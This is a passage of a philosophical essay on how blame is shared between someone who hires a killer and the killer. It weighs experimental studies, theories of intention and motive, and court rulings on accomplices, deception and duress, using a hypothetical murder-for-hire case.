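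The rankings may differ partly because nobody in these company stories was trying to do harm. Gantman and colleagues acknowledge that all the damage was an accident or a side effect, and that participants may have thought the people carrying out the decision did not fully know what would follow. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unintended harm does not always shift blame towards the decision-maker. In the third experiment of Cheung and colleagues, an instigator who did not intend the death got less blame compared with the killer.

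A better explanation may be that installing a rig is ordinary work, while beating someone up is wrong whether or not she dies. When the job itself is innocent, people want to know who made the decision that turned it into a disaster, but a person who carries out an attack can't claim to have been doing innocent work. This would explain both sets of results, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the nature of the job. It may also matter that the agents were companies, and that a decision-maker usually has power over others.

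The killing story is closer to Carol and Dan's case because Victor's death is the purpose of Dan's job, not an unintended result of innocent work.

### Does acting through someone else look better?

These experiments compare two people who took part in the same harm. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) instead compared someone who does harm directly with someone who does it through another person. They remark that few people would openly argue that a mobster is less culpable for using a hit man than for pulling the trigger. But their stories are about business, and the main one is about a company with a cancer drug that patients badly need.

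In one version the company raises the price from 3 to 9 dollars a pill. In another it sells the drug to a smaller firm, which raises the price to 9 dollars. In a third it makes the same sale, knowing that the buyer will raise the price. In the last it keeps the drug and pays another firm 100,000 dollars to sell it for 9 dollars under that firm's name. This version is most like hiring a killer, since the company chooses the result and pays somebody else to bring it about.

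In Experiment 2A, 518 people from Kentucky each read one version and rated how unethical the company was, from 1 to 10. In Experiment 2B, 43 people from Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four versions together.

| What the company does | Rating when people saw one version | Rating when people saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sells the drug, and the buyer raises the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
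| Sells it knowing that the buyer will raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Pays another firm to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version were more lenient whenever the company acted through another firm, even if it had full knowledge and control. People who saw all four versions were more lenient only about the plain sale, where the company might not have known what the buyer would do. When the company clearly knew, they rated it almost the same as a company that raised the price itself.

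Paharia and colleagues call the leniency a bias. Part of their case comes from an earlier experiment in which the indirect route did more harm, because the buyer raised the price to 15 dollars. People who saw only one version rated the direct price rise as worse, but people who compared the two rated the sale as worse. These judgments can't both be right, but the researchers admit that the conflict doesn't show which to trust, since a side-by-side comparison can also make people overlook something important.

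They trust the comparison for two further reasons. First, people were still lenient when the company could not claim lack of foreknowledge or lack of control, the most plausible excuses for someone who acts indirectly. Second, the leniency seemed to depend on people not thinking about why the company had used another firm. In Experiment 3, participants who first considered whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity gave it an average rating of 5.42, while those who considered this only after rating the company gave it 4.40. The company that raised the price itself was rated 6.36.

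This argument is good but not conclusive. Forty-three people are too few to rule out a small remaining preference for acting indirectly, and people who rate four similar stories together may be trying to look consistent. Still, the preference nearly vanished when people could see what they were comparing, as one would expect if Carol's choice of method makes little difference to her blame and people miss this when they hear only about the hiring.

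Paharia and colleagues also suggest that these participants may have been lenient because they treated responsibility as a fixed quantity, although nobody had asked them to divide it.

In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a related preference when they repeated an earlier experiment. In the experiment's story, an official who wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting a liver transplant can either lower the man's priority or raise everybody else's. Participants in Hong Kong and the United States tended to think that lowering the man's priority was worse, although the effect was weaker than in the original experiment. Nobody in the story acts through another person, so the result supports only the general idea that people judge indirect harm less harshly.

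### Paying to punish

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting students in Zurich spend real money to punish each other, whereas giving a rating is free. The students played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with five for each person, or unfairly, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the third and fourth. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, either the third or the fourth player could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

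When the first player chose the unfair split, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment and the second player lost 0.75. When he left the choice to the second player, who then chose the unfair split, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. Delegating therefore cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. Players seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent delegated when punishment was possible and 17 per cent did when it was not.

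In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die that had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. If it did, he lost 2.98 points. The second players had also chosen unfairly 40 per cent of the time, although participants didn't know that the odds matched. First players lost less than half as much when a second player freely chose the unfair split as when the die produced it.

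Bazargan-Forward holds that someone who gets a friend to kill is liable on the same basis as someone who uses an equally reliable machine. People in Zurich did not punish as if they agreed, but the first player had left the decision to the second and never asked for an unfair one. Carol would have done the same if she had let Dan decide whether Victor should live and promised to pay him either way. Instead, she decided she wanted Victor dead and gave Dan a reason to kill him.

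Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that brings out this difference. Each person's share is how much he raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total rise. This measure predicted punishment better than those based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind the players meant to be.

In the main experiment, 39 per cent of groups ended with the unfair split. When the first player delegated, 40 per cent did, so delegating hardly raised the risk. If the people punishing had expected this behaviour, the measure would have assigned the first player about 2 per cent of the responsibility. But he received about a quarter of the two players' punishment, so people must have blamed him for something else, perhaps for not guaranteeing a fair split when he could have.

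In an invented example, the chance that anybody will murder Victor is close to zero before Carol makes her offer and 60 per cent afterwards. Dan raises it to 100 per cent by killing him, so Carol's share is 60 per cent and Dan's is 40. The measure that predicts light punishment for a delegating player therefore predicts harsher punishment for Carol than for Dan. Like other shares, these don't measure how much blame either of them deserves.

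### How it feels to give or follow orders

People may feel differently about their own part than observers do. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had women in Brussels take turns as a commander, a person at a keyboard and a victim. The person at the keyboard could give the victim a real, painful electric shock. In some rounds she chose whether to do it and earned five cents for each shock. In others the commander chose and gave the order, and both earned the money.

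In the first experiment, participants said they felt 89 per cent responsible when they chose and gave the shocks themselves, and 81.5 per cent when they ordered them. The difference was not significant. When they gave shocks on orders, they reported only 41 per cent.

The researchers also used a less direct measure, asking participants to estimate the short delay between each key press and the tone it produced. People usually perceive such delays as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action. Participants estimated 437 milliseconds when they chose freely at the keyboard and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched someone else choose, so by this measure, giving an order did not increase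 their sense of agency over the shock.

Caspar and colleagues call this result socially pessimistic because neither the person who gave the order nor the person who obeyed it seemed to feel full agency. They suspect that commanders said they were responsible because they knew they ought to be. That may be right, but estimating a delay is very different from feeling guilt. The groups were also small, and everybody knew they would play all three roles. Commanders did not behave consistently worse, either. They ordered slightly more shocks than they delivered personally in the first experiment, and fewer in the second.

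In later work from Brussels, described in Discover Magazine's *What Happens in Our Brain When We're Given Questionable Orders?*, civilians' sense of agency dropped as much under orders as that of military officer cadets. Feeling less responsible does not excuse the person who obeys, who may still be just as much to blame. Patrick Haggard said in PBS's *how the nazis defense of just following orders plays out* that an earlier experiment did not legitimate the Nuremberg defence, the plea of Nazi defendants that they were only following orders.

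Malter, Kim and Metcalfe's *Feelings of Culpability* (2021) seems to contradict the Brussels result. The researchers asked 1,490 people to imagine programming a self-driving car to protect either its driver or pedestrians, or being a mayor with a hard decision about COVID-19. Some made the decision themselves, while others followed a superior's order. All then learned that their action had led to a tragedy. In a summary of the work, the researchers report that, contrary to their expectations, the people who had obeyed felt more responsible, guilty and regretful than those who had decided for themselves.

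In an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *"Just Following Orders" Doesn't Let You Off the Hook Psychologically*, Maayan Malter describes an experiment in which observers, too, wrongly predicted that the person who made the decision would feel worse than the person who obeyed. The prediction may have been wrong because people who obeyed could imagine having refused. SPSP's *what happens when you just follow orders* quotes one answer, "I should have pushed back on the CEO".

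The dilemmas may also explain the difference from the Brussels results. Someone who chooses between a driver and some pedestrians can tell herself that she picked the lesser evil, while someone who followed an order may not have that comfort. People who shock a stranger for five cents can't justify it that way, whether or not they were ordered to. The scenarios were also imaginary, whereas the shocks were real.

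Everyone in the study by Malter and her colleagues carried out the action personally, so neither group corresponds to Carol. The comparison is between Dan killing on Carol's orders and Dan killing on his own initiative. If Dan felt guiltier for having obeyed, we would learn something about his conscience but not whether Carol is worse.

### Does it matter what most people think?

Gantman and colleagues warn against using their ratings as a guide to how we should assign blame. Even if every participant blamed Dan more than Carol, they could all be making the same mistake. In the experiments on drug prices, people's answers changed with the number of stories they were shown, which shows how easily such a mistake could happen.

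Surveys can still help with the moral question if they reveal why people judge as they do. If people blame the killer more because he uses physical force, for example, we could ask whether force deserves that weight. There is reason to doubt it, since a hit man who shoots from a rooftop or leaves a bomb under a car doesn't seem less to blame than one who uses a knife. Someone who thinks ordering a killing is as bad as carrying it out could then explain the opposing intuition without accepting it. But Cheung and colleagues have not shown that force is the reason people blame the killer more.

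Philosophers also often appeal to what most people would say, and surveys can test those claims. Blomberg, for example, expects most people to blame Stringer when he tricks Omar into a killing. Experiments on force and manipulation are relevant to cases like that one, and Robinson and Darley's survey of attitudes to accomplices to people like Ben and Sal.

Ordinary opinion has a more official role in legal questions of causation. Cheung and colleagues cite *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, a British case from 1953, for the rule that courts must settle these questions "as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it". If most jurors think a killer caused a death more than the man who sent him did, a court has some reason to take notice. But the rule is about who caused the harm, and participants in these experiments disagreed far more with the claim that the instigator and the killer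 were equal causes than with the claim that they were equally to blame.

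## How do intention and motive change the assessment?

In Cheung and colleagues' experiments, people blamed the instigator about as much as the killer once they knew that the instigator had wanted the victim dead. Dan might try to use this reasoning in his own defence. He had nothing against Victor and would have been just as happy to earn 20,000 pounds by painting Carol's house. If only Carol wanted Victor dead, perhaps she should take most of the blame.

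### Is the death only a side effect for Dan?

Dan's excuse resembles an appeal to the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes this as the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In a common example, one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby, while another bombs those people to frighten their government into surrendering.

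We can tell the pilots apart by asking whether their plans would still succeed if nobody died. If the neighbours are all away, the first pilot has still destroyed the factory, but the second has failed. Similarly, if Dan shoots and misses, and Victor then emigrates, Dan hasn't done what Carol is paying him for and must either try again or give up the fee. He therefore intends Victor's death as a means to his fee, just as Carol intends it as a means to her inheritance.

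Neither Carol nor Dan wants the death for its own sake. Carol would have been content if Victor had signed the family money over to her, and Dan with a different job. But this is true of nearly everyone who kills for gain, and it shows only that the death is not their final goal.

Little changes if Carol pays Dan in advance. He then kills Victor to keep his side of the bargain, perhaps because he wants more work, rather than to get the money, but the bargain still requires him to kill Victor.

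Dan could try a cleverer version of the excuse, based on what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the pilot who bombs civilians doesn't strictly need them to be dead, because he only needs the enemy to believe they are until the war is over. Dan could likewise say that he only needed Carol to think Victor was dead, and Carol could say that she only needed a death certificate.

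This shows that it can be hard to say exactly what someone's plan requires, but it doesn't help Dan. He could have faked a photograph of the body and sent Victor abroad. Instead he chose to convince Carol by killing Victor, and people intend the means they choose even if a gentler one would have worked. A burglar who smashes a window intends to smash it, even though he only needed a way in.

If Dan puts a bomb under Victor's car, knowing that Victor's driver will be in it, the driver's death really is a side effect, because neither Dan nor Carol needs it. That hardly excuses them, since the doctrine permits side effects only in pursuit of a good end, and they have none. So even if Dan could show that Victor's death was a side effect too, it wouldn't help him. Sal, who keeps the price of the gun whether or not Victor dies, can more plausibly claim not to intend the death, but he can't appeal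 to a good end either.

### The act and the goal behind it

Carol and Dan each have an immediate aim and a further goal. Dan's immediate aim is to hit Victor, and Carol's is to get Dan to accept her offer. Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, tested how much observers care about each kind of aim. In their terms, *proximal intent* means being aware of and controlling the act itself, and *distal intent* means having the larger goal in mind while doing it.

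The two usually go together, but one can be present without the other. In an example that Plaks and Robinson adapt from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his rich uncle's house to run him over. On the way, he means to brake but presses the accelerator and hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man is thinking about killing his uncle at the time, but he doesn't hit him on purpose.

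In their first study, 149 students in Toronto read about Alex, who wants to kill Linda and plans to drown her in a lake. Linda dies in every version, but the versions differ in Alex's thoughts and his control over what happened. The students rated how responsible and blameworthy he was, how intentional his action was, and how negatively people should judge him. The table gives the average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

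| Alex at the moment of Linda's death | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Acts on purpose, with the goal of killing her in mind | 5.69 |
| Has the goal in mind, but she dies by accident as she tries to escape | 5.07 |
| Pulls the fatal rope on purpose, but without the goal in mind | 4.34 |
| Neither acts on purpose nor has the goal in mind | 3.67 |

Both kinds of aim made the judgments harsher. How much the goal mattered depended partly on where the story was set. Half of the students read a version set in Russia, with characters called Igor and Svetlana. When the killer had the goal in mind but the death was an accident, these students rated him 5.68, while those who read about Alex and Linda rated him 4.34. Plaks and Robinson think that people picture distant events more abstractly and so pay more attention to what the person was trying to achieve. The Russian version also changed the characters'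 nationality, which may itself have affected the judgments.

In a later study, 165 students judged a woman who planned to poison her husband at dinner. Students who believed more strongly in free will judged her more harshly when she poured the poison on purpose while thinking about something else. Belief in free will made no significant difference when she was thinking about killing him but he died from an allergy to another dish. Plaks and Robinson suggest that people understand free will mainly as control over their actions, and less as control over their thoughts.

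In that study, strong and weak believers in free will both rated the woman with neither kind of intent more harshly than the woman with only one, which is hard to explain. In the first study, people judged Alex most favorably when he had neither. The studies therefore give good evidence that people can tell the two aims apart, but weaker evidence about how people weigh them against each other.

Carol and Dan both belong in the top row of the table, where it made almost no difference whether the killer was Canadian or Russian. Dan fires on purpose in order to kill Victor and earn his fee, and Carol makes her offer on purpose in order to have Victor killed and inherit. The two middle rows can't be used to compare Carol, as the person with the goal, to Dan, as the person who controls the act, because those rows describe one man whose plan has gone wrong.

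How a lawyer tells the story could still affect a jury. Plaks and Robinson suggest that prosecutors may do well to talk about a defendant's thoughts, and defence lawyers about the action. If Carol and Dan were tried together, a jury that heard mostly about her greed and his marksmanship might overlook his greed.

### Different motives for the same killing

Plaks and Robinson kept the killer's motive the same in every version of a story, so their results don't show whether some motives are worse than others. Suppose that Carol intends Victor's death in each of the following cases and that only her reasons for wanting it, and the facts behind them, change:

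- She hates him and wants him dead for its own sake.
- She wants the inheritance.
- She wants revenge, because he killed her daughter and a jury acquitted him.
- She wants to end his suffering, because he is dying in agony and has begged for help.
- She wants to stop him, because he is a dictator who will order a massacre tomorrow.

Few people would blame her equally in all five. One explanation comes from quality-of-will theories, which make blame depend on how much an action shows that the person cares, or fails to care, about what matters morally. Nomy Arpaly, who has developed one of these theories, distinguishes ill will from a mere lack of good will. She focuses on what moves people, which may differ from what they believe about themselves. In her best-known example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because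 he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he wouldn't put it that way.

On this view, Carol's motive affects her blame because it shows what moved her. When she acts from mercy, she is responding to Victor's pain, which is a real moral consideration, though she may be wrong to think that it justifies killing him. Revenge is more mixed, because she is responding to a terrible wrong, but Victor's death does nothing for her daughter. When she kills for the inheritance, she is not responding to anything Victor has done or needs, and he is only an obstacle to her getting the money.

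The hit man's usual motive, a willingness to kill for pay without caring about the victim, is much the same as greed. Dan wants the money and cares too little about Victor's life to turn it down. The same is true of Carol when she wants the inheritance. Working for a client doesn't make Dan's motive any better, though it makes it look more businesslike.

Arpaly measures how much people care partly by what it would take to stop them acting on that concern. Someone who goes on helping others while depressed cares more than someone who helps only when it is easy. By a similar test, a man who will kill for 200 pounds seems to give less weight to a life than one who would do it only for 200,000. But a hit man's fee is poor evidence of his scruples, because he may charge more when the victim has bodyguards or when he knows the client is rich.

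### Can a good motive make the killing permissible?

The mercy and dictator cases differ from the others in more than motive. Victor is begging to die in one and about to have people massacred in the other, and these facts might give somebody a reason to kill him whatever Carol's reasons are. To isolate her motive, we have to keep the facts the same and change only her reason for acting. Suppose Victor is about to order the massacre and killing him is the only way to prevent it, but Carol has him killed because she wants his money.

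Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, separates whether an act is permissible from what it means that a person was willing to do it for the reason she did. Scanlon argues that people's reasons for acting do not usually bear directly on permissibility. If it is permissible to have the dictator killed, it is permissible for greedy Carol as well as for someone trying to save lives. But her greed gives the act a different *meaning*, in Scanlon's sense, both for her and for other people. The villagers might be glad that she did it and still not want her as a friend.

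He allows that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly, because they help predict what someone will do next. If Carol wants the dictator's money, she may also have his other heirs killed. That gives people a reason to stop her, but the reason is the danger to the heirs.

Scanlon therefore rejects the doctrine of double effect. A defender could reply that he has chosen a version that is easy to attack. According to Karol Wołk, Scanlon criticises an absolutist version, on which permissibility depends only on the agent's intention. Someone could hold the more modest view that intention is one of several factors that affect permissibility.

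This disagreement matters for the dictator but not for the original story, because everyone agrees that Carol and Dan may not kill Victor for money. Their motives can still affect how much blame they deserve. In Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to judge that their attitudes have damaged their relationship with other people and to treat them differently as a result. Carol's mother would have reason to see Carol as a daughter who had her own brother killed for money. She has no such relationship with Dan, but she could still condemn him for treating her son's life as worth less than his fee.

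Ordinary people also seem to separate an act from the person who does it. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants thought it was right to kill one person to save others but took a poor view of the character of someone who wanted to do it. It also describes a study of a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. Participants attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness, when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. This makes motives hard to study, because people who hear that one client acted from hatred and another from mercy may also imagine that the two clients intended different things.

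### Is cold indifference worse than hatred?

Suppose Carol hates Victor and Dan feels nothing about him. People disagree about which attitude is worse, and each view has some merit.

Indifference is arguably worse than hatred, because a hater at least takes the victim seriously. Carol may hate Victor for something she thinks he did, and she might stop if she learned that he hadn't done it. Dan's attitude doesn't depend on anything about Victor, so there is nothing Victor could explain or apologise for. It would also have been easy for Dan to refuse, since he only had to go without some money, while someone full of hatred has to struggle against it.

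Hatred seems worse because Carol wants Victor to be harmed, while Dan merely doesn't mind. If Victor offers Dan 25,000 pounds to go away, Dan will probably take it. Carol won't, because she wants Victor dead more than she wants the money. She may hope that he suffers, or that he knows who sent the killer. Arpaly's distinction between ill will and a mere lack of good will helps to explain why this seems worse. Dan gives Victor's life too little weight as a reason not to kill him, while Carol counts his death as a gain.

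One of the points against indifference has little to do with motive. If hatred makes it hard for Carol to control herself, her loss of control might partly excuse her, but the hatred itself would not. Even that excuse is weak for someone who has spent months finding a hit man and saving up for his fee.

Hatred therefore seems a somewhat worse motive for this killing, provided that Victor did nothing to deserve it and that Carol and Dan had equal control over their actions. Dan may still have the worse character overall, since Carol might be kind to everyone except her brother. The comparison doesn't apply to the original story, because Carol doesn't hate Victor there either.

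### When the killer goes further than the order

So far both people have intended the same death. Suppose instead that Carol pays Dan to break Victor's legs, and Dan kills him. If Dan decides for himself to shoot Victor, he is to blame for an intentional killing and Carol is not. She is to blame for ordering the beating and for risking Victor's life. How large that risk was depends on what she knew. If she knew that the last two men Dan beat up had died, she had reason to expect that Victor might die too, and she may be nearly as much to blame as someone who ordered a killing.

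Blame also depends on what the instigator ordered. Neither "frighten him" nor "put him in hospital for six months" is an order to kill, but whoever gives the second accepts a much greater risk that the victim will die. English law goes further and treats an intention to cause really serious injury as enough for murder if the victim dies. This rule is harsh if a murder conviction is supposed to show that the person wanted a death.

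The law has become more careful about convicting instigators and helpers who only foresaw that somebody might kill. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the judges Hughes and Toulson started from the principle that an accomplice is guilty of the same offence as the person who carries it out. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* explains that courts had previously been willing to convict an accomplice who foresaw that the other person might kill. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong and that the accomplice must have intended to assist or encourage the crime, with whatever state of mind the crime itself requires. Foresight can still be evidence of intention, so Carol's knowledge of Dan's record might persuade a jury that she wanted him to do more than injure Victor's legs.

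In *P. v. Nero*, the California Court of Appeal held that a jury may convict an accomplice of a less serious form of homicide than the person who did the killing.

### When the killer does less than the order

In the opposite case, Carol orders a death and Dan only wounds Victor. Perhaps he loses his nerve, or he never meant to kill anyone and hopes that a wound will satisfy her. If he meant only to wound, he is to blame for a wounding, while Carol is to blame for trying to have her brother killed. Any credit for Victor's survival belongs to Dan, since Carol wanted Victor dead and did nothing to bring about his survival.

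The English Court of Appeal took a different view of a similar mismatch in *Regina v. Richards* (1973). Isabelle Richards hired two men to beat up her husband badly enough to put him in hospital for a month. They attacked him in an alley after she gave them a signal. His injuries were less serious than she had wanted, and he didn't need to stay in hospital. The trial court convicted the men of unlawful wounding, but convicted Richards of a more serious offence, wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm.

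The Court of Appeal quashed Richards's conviction for the more serious offence. The two men had committed only unlawful wounding, and the judges held that she could not be guilty of a graver crime than the one the men had committed at her request. This reasoning fits the traditional theory that an accomplice's guilt derives from that of the person who carries out the crime, since it is hard to see how guilt derived from the two men could be greater than theirs.

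But both offences involved the same wound. The main difference between them was the intention behind it, and Richards had the worse intention. The ruling therefore gave her the benefit of the men's milder intention, although she had asked for something worse. A defender of the ruling could say that her husband never suffered the injuries she ordered, which would have put him in hospital for a month. That is a good reason not to blame her for causing those injuries, but the more serious charge was that she intended serious harm when she had him attacked.

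The ruling is even less convincing as a view of moral blame. As Feinberg insisted, nobody can transfer guilt to another person, so it makes no sense to limit Richards's guilt to that of the men. She was to blame because of what she wanted and did. If the men held back out of pity, they might be less to blame than she was, but their pity would not reduce her blame.

The House of Lords disapproved *Richards* fourteen years later in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), usually known as *R v Howe*. The judges considered whether someone who pressures another person to kill can be guilty of murder if the killer is guilty only of manslaughter. The question arose from the case of Burke and Clarkson, which LawTeacher's *R v Howe* summarises. Burke said he had agreed to kill a man because he was afraid of Clarkson, but that the gun then went off by accident. If the jury had believed him about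 the accident, he might have been guilty only of manslaughter, even though Clarkson had wanted the man dead. The jury convicted both men of murder, so the Lords did not need to settle the question to decide the appeal, but they rejected the idea that the killer's lesser offence must limit the instigator's.

Chin (2001), writing for the California Supreme Court in *People v. McCoy*, a case about a drive-by shooting, also concluded that an accomplice may be guilty of a more serious homicide than the killer, because the killer may have a defence or extenuating circumstance that applies only to him. The court looked at what all the participants did together, but judged each one's guilt by that person's own state of mind. If mental illness reduced Dan's crime to manslaughter, for example, this would be no reason to reduce Carol's.

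The moral argument supports this rule. What Dan does determines which harm Carol may have to answer for, since she can't be to blame for a death that never happened. Once we know what the harm was, neither person's intention limits how much the other can be blamed for it.

### When the killer has a grudge of his own

Suppose Carol hires Dan to kill Victor, and Dan then discovers that Victor is the man who ruined his father. He now wants to kill Victor even without the fee. His motive has changed from greed to revenge, but Carol's blame hardly changes, because her offer led him to look for Victor and Victor dies in roughly the way she intended.

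The result is different if Dan's grudge leads him to kill somebody else. He might leave Victor alone and shoot Victor's wife, who once testified against Dan. English authorities suggest that Carol would not be guilty of this murder, because Dan deliberately chose another victim. If he had aimed at Victor and hit the wife by mistake, Carol would be guilty. The distinction seems fair, because Dan would then have been trying to do what Carol asked rather than acting on his own plan.

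A killer is harder to judge when he goes to the right victim but kills for a reason that has little to do with the order. In *R v Calhaem* (1985), a woman had hired a man to commit a murder. He testified that he had never meant to go through with it and killed the victim only because she screamed and he panicked. The Court of Appeal still upheld the client's conviction because the killing was within the scope of what she had authorised. The court contrasted this with a hypothetical case in which a man who has been encouraged to commit a murder joins a riot at a football match and kills a stranger who happens to be the intended victim, so that the encouragement has nothing to do with the death.

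If the killer in *Calhaem* was telling the truth, his client was like the man who accidentally ran over his uncle. She got the death she wanted, though not quite as she had planned, and from her point of view it was lucky that he panicked. Yet she had paid a man to confront the victim, and violence is hardly a chance result of that. The way the death came about might slightly reduce her blame for it, but does not excuse her for ordering it.

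### When a well-meaning instigator hires a mercenary

The dictator case allows for one more mismatch. Suppose Carol is trying to prevent the massacre and has good reason to think nothing else will work. She hires Dan because he is the best shot in the country. Dan doesn't care about the villagers and would have killed one of them for the same fee.

If killing the dictator is permissible, Scanlon's view implies that it is permissible for Dan too, since the same lives are at stake whatever he thinks about them. Dan's indifference to whether he kills a tyrant or a villager is ugly, but it doesn't make the shooting wrong. Gardner would judge Dan more harshly, because Dan can't defend the shooting by pointing to a massacre that played no part in his reasoning.

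On Bazargan-Forward's theory of authority, the killing has Carol's purpose, so Dan carries out a rescue even if he thinks of it as a job. But this doesn't show that he cared about the villagers, because he never cared about that purpose. If he had turned down other jobs and accepted this one because of the massacre, the fee would be compatible with a good motive, as a surgeon's salary is.

Carol is responsible for choosing someone like Dan, but hiring a greedy man doesn't make her greedy, just as hiring men who held back didn't make Mrs Richards milder. If Carol knows that Dan is careless about bystanders, or that he will use her money to set himself up in business, those are bad consequences of her plan. Her good motive doesn't excuse her for ignoring them, and she should have looked for someone better.

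## How do threats, orders and deception shift the blame?

So far, Dan has known what he was doing and could have turned the job down. Many real killers have less knowledge or choice. Somebody may have lied to them, threatened their families or recruited them at fourteen. We blame these killers less, but it isn't clear that we should blame the instigator more, since Carol was already fully to blame for Victor's death when Dan was a willing professional.

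### A killer who doesn't know

Suppose Dan is Victor's nurse. Carol poisons Victor's heart medicine, and Dan, who suspects nothing, gives him a fatal dose. Dan isn't to blame for the death. Lawyers call someone in his position an *innocent agent* and treat Carol as the murderer, just as if she had given Victor the poison herself.

This can apply even when the plan goes wrong. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder.

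Carol's legal position has changed, because she is now the killer rather than an accomplice. Her share of the blame has risen from about half to all of it. But her level of blame for Victor's death seems the same as before, since she wanted the same thing and took equally effective steps to get it. She has also treated Dan differently. She has made an honest man kill his patient, which he will have to live with, though she hasn't corrupted him as she might have done by hiring him.

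Dan's ignorance excuses him only if it isn't his own fault. If the medicine smelled of bleach and he gave it to Victor anyway, he would be to blame for serious carelessness, but not for an intentional killing.

### A killer who believes a lie

Carol could also let Dan know that he is killing someone but deceive him about the reason. In Blomberg's example, Stringer uses fabricated evidence to persuade Omar that Mouzone murdered his lover.

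A useful test is to ask how much Dan would be to blame if the lie were true. Suppose Carol tells him that Victor has murdered a child. Even if Victor had, Dan would have no right to execute him, so believing the story can't excuse Dan completely. Now suppose Carol convinces Dan that Victor is about to blow up a school and that nobody else can get there in time. If that were true, Dan could permissibly shoot him. If Dan had good reason to believe it, he is hardly to blame for the death, and he is more like the nurse than a hit man.

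The test works only if the lie affected Dan's decision. If he would have shot Victor for the fee whatever Carol told him, the story about the school does not reduce his blame. He may also have believed it too easily because he wanted the 20,000 pounds.

If Blomberg is right that Stringer is just as much to blame when he tells Omar the truth, lying doesn't make Carol more to blame for the death. But she wrongs Dan by getting him to do something he would have refused if he had known the facts.

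### Does it matter that somebody planned it?

An instigator can also steer a killer by changing his circumstances. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 Americans about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version the government causes the shortage so that the workers will attack, and in the other it does so by accident.

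In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always plans an attack on a village called Shaki. The workers never know about the plan, and in one version they attack a different village, Nobi. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more blame.

| | Workers' blame | Government's blame |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the shortage is an accident | 5.32 | 5.05 |
| First experiment: the government plans the attack | 4.35 | 6.27 |
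| Second experiment: the workers attack the wrong village | 4.27 | 6.01 |
| Second experiment: the workers attack the planned village | 3.89 | 6.05 |

Participants blamed the workers less when they did exactly what the government intended. In the second experiment the difference was small, but it appeared even though participants blamed the government equally in both versions. Phillips and Shaw then used four different stories to test whether people were moving blame from the killer to the planner. How far participants thought the planner had *made* the killer act helped explain why they blamed the killer less, but how badly they thought the planner had behaved did not. So these participants don't seem to have been dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

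Their leniency is hard to defend, though. The workers are equally hungry in every version, and in a final experiment with 300 people, participants did not think the situation did more to cause the killings when somebody had created it on purpose. It would be odd if a plan the workers had never heard of made them less to blame for massacring Shaki than for massacring Nobi.

A hit man does know his client's plan, but he can't expect the same leniency. In Cheung and colleagues' third experiment, the killer's blame hardly fell when the instigator wanted a death. That may be because an offer of money, unlike a famine, leaves a person free to carry on as before.

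### A killer under threat

Suppose Carol threatens Dan instead of paying him. She sends him a photograph of his daughter at the school gates and tells him that the girl will be killed unless Victor dies. Dan has good reason to believe her, and he shoots Victor.

Dan still decides to shoot, and he may plan the killing as carefully as any professional, but most people would blame him far less. Martin and Cushman (2016) note that people condemn coerced agents less for the outcomes they cause. In *Culpability and Duress*, Rosen discusses a real soldier who, at gunpoint, took part in a massacre of civilian prisoners. Rosen argues that someone in this position can act freely and wrongly and still not be blameworthy.

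Quality-of-will theories offer one explanation. A man who kills Victor for 20,000 pounds shows that Victor's life means little to him, whereas a man who kills Victor to save his own daughter may value Victor's life as much as anybody does and still be unable to let her die.

The strength of Dan's excuse depends on the threat. If Carol threatens only to burn his 20,000-pound car, killing Victor to save it is hardly better than killing him for 20,000 pounds. The excuse is also weaker if Dan could have taken his daughter somewhere safe and called the police, or if he brought the threat on himself. Even for lesser crimes, English courts refuse to excuse people who chose to join a gang when they should have foreseen that it might force them to break the law.

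Kaiserman would hold Carol more responsible for Victor's death when she threatens Dan than when she pays him, because on his account such a threat makes her the outright cause. On Blomberg's view, she was already fully to blame when she paid. That seems right, since Victor's mother would have just as much to reproach Carol with if Carol had paid for the killing. Carol has more to answer for overall when she uses the threat, but only because she has also terrorised Dan and threatened a child.

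### Why English courts refuse the defence

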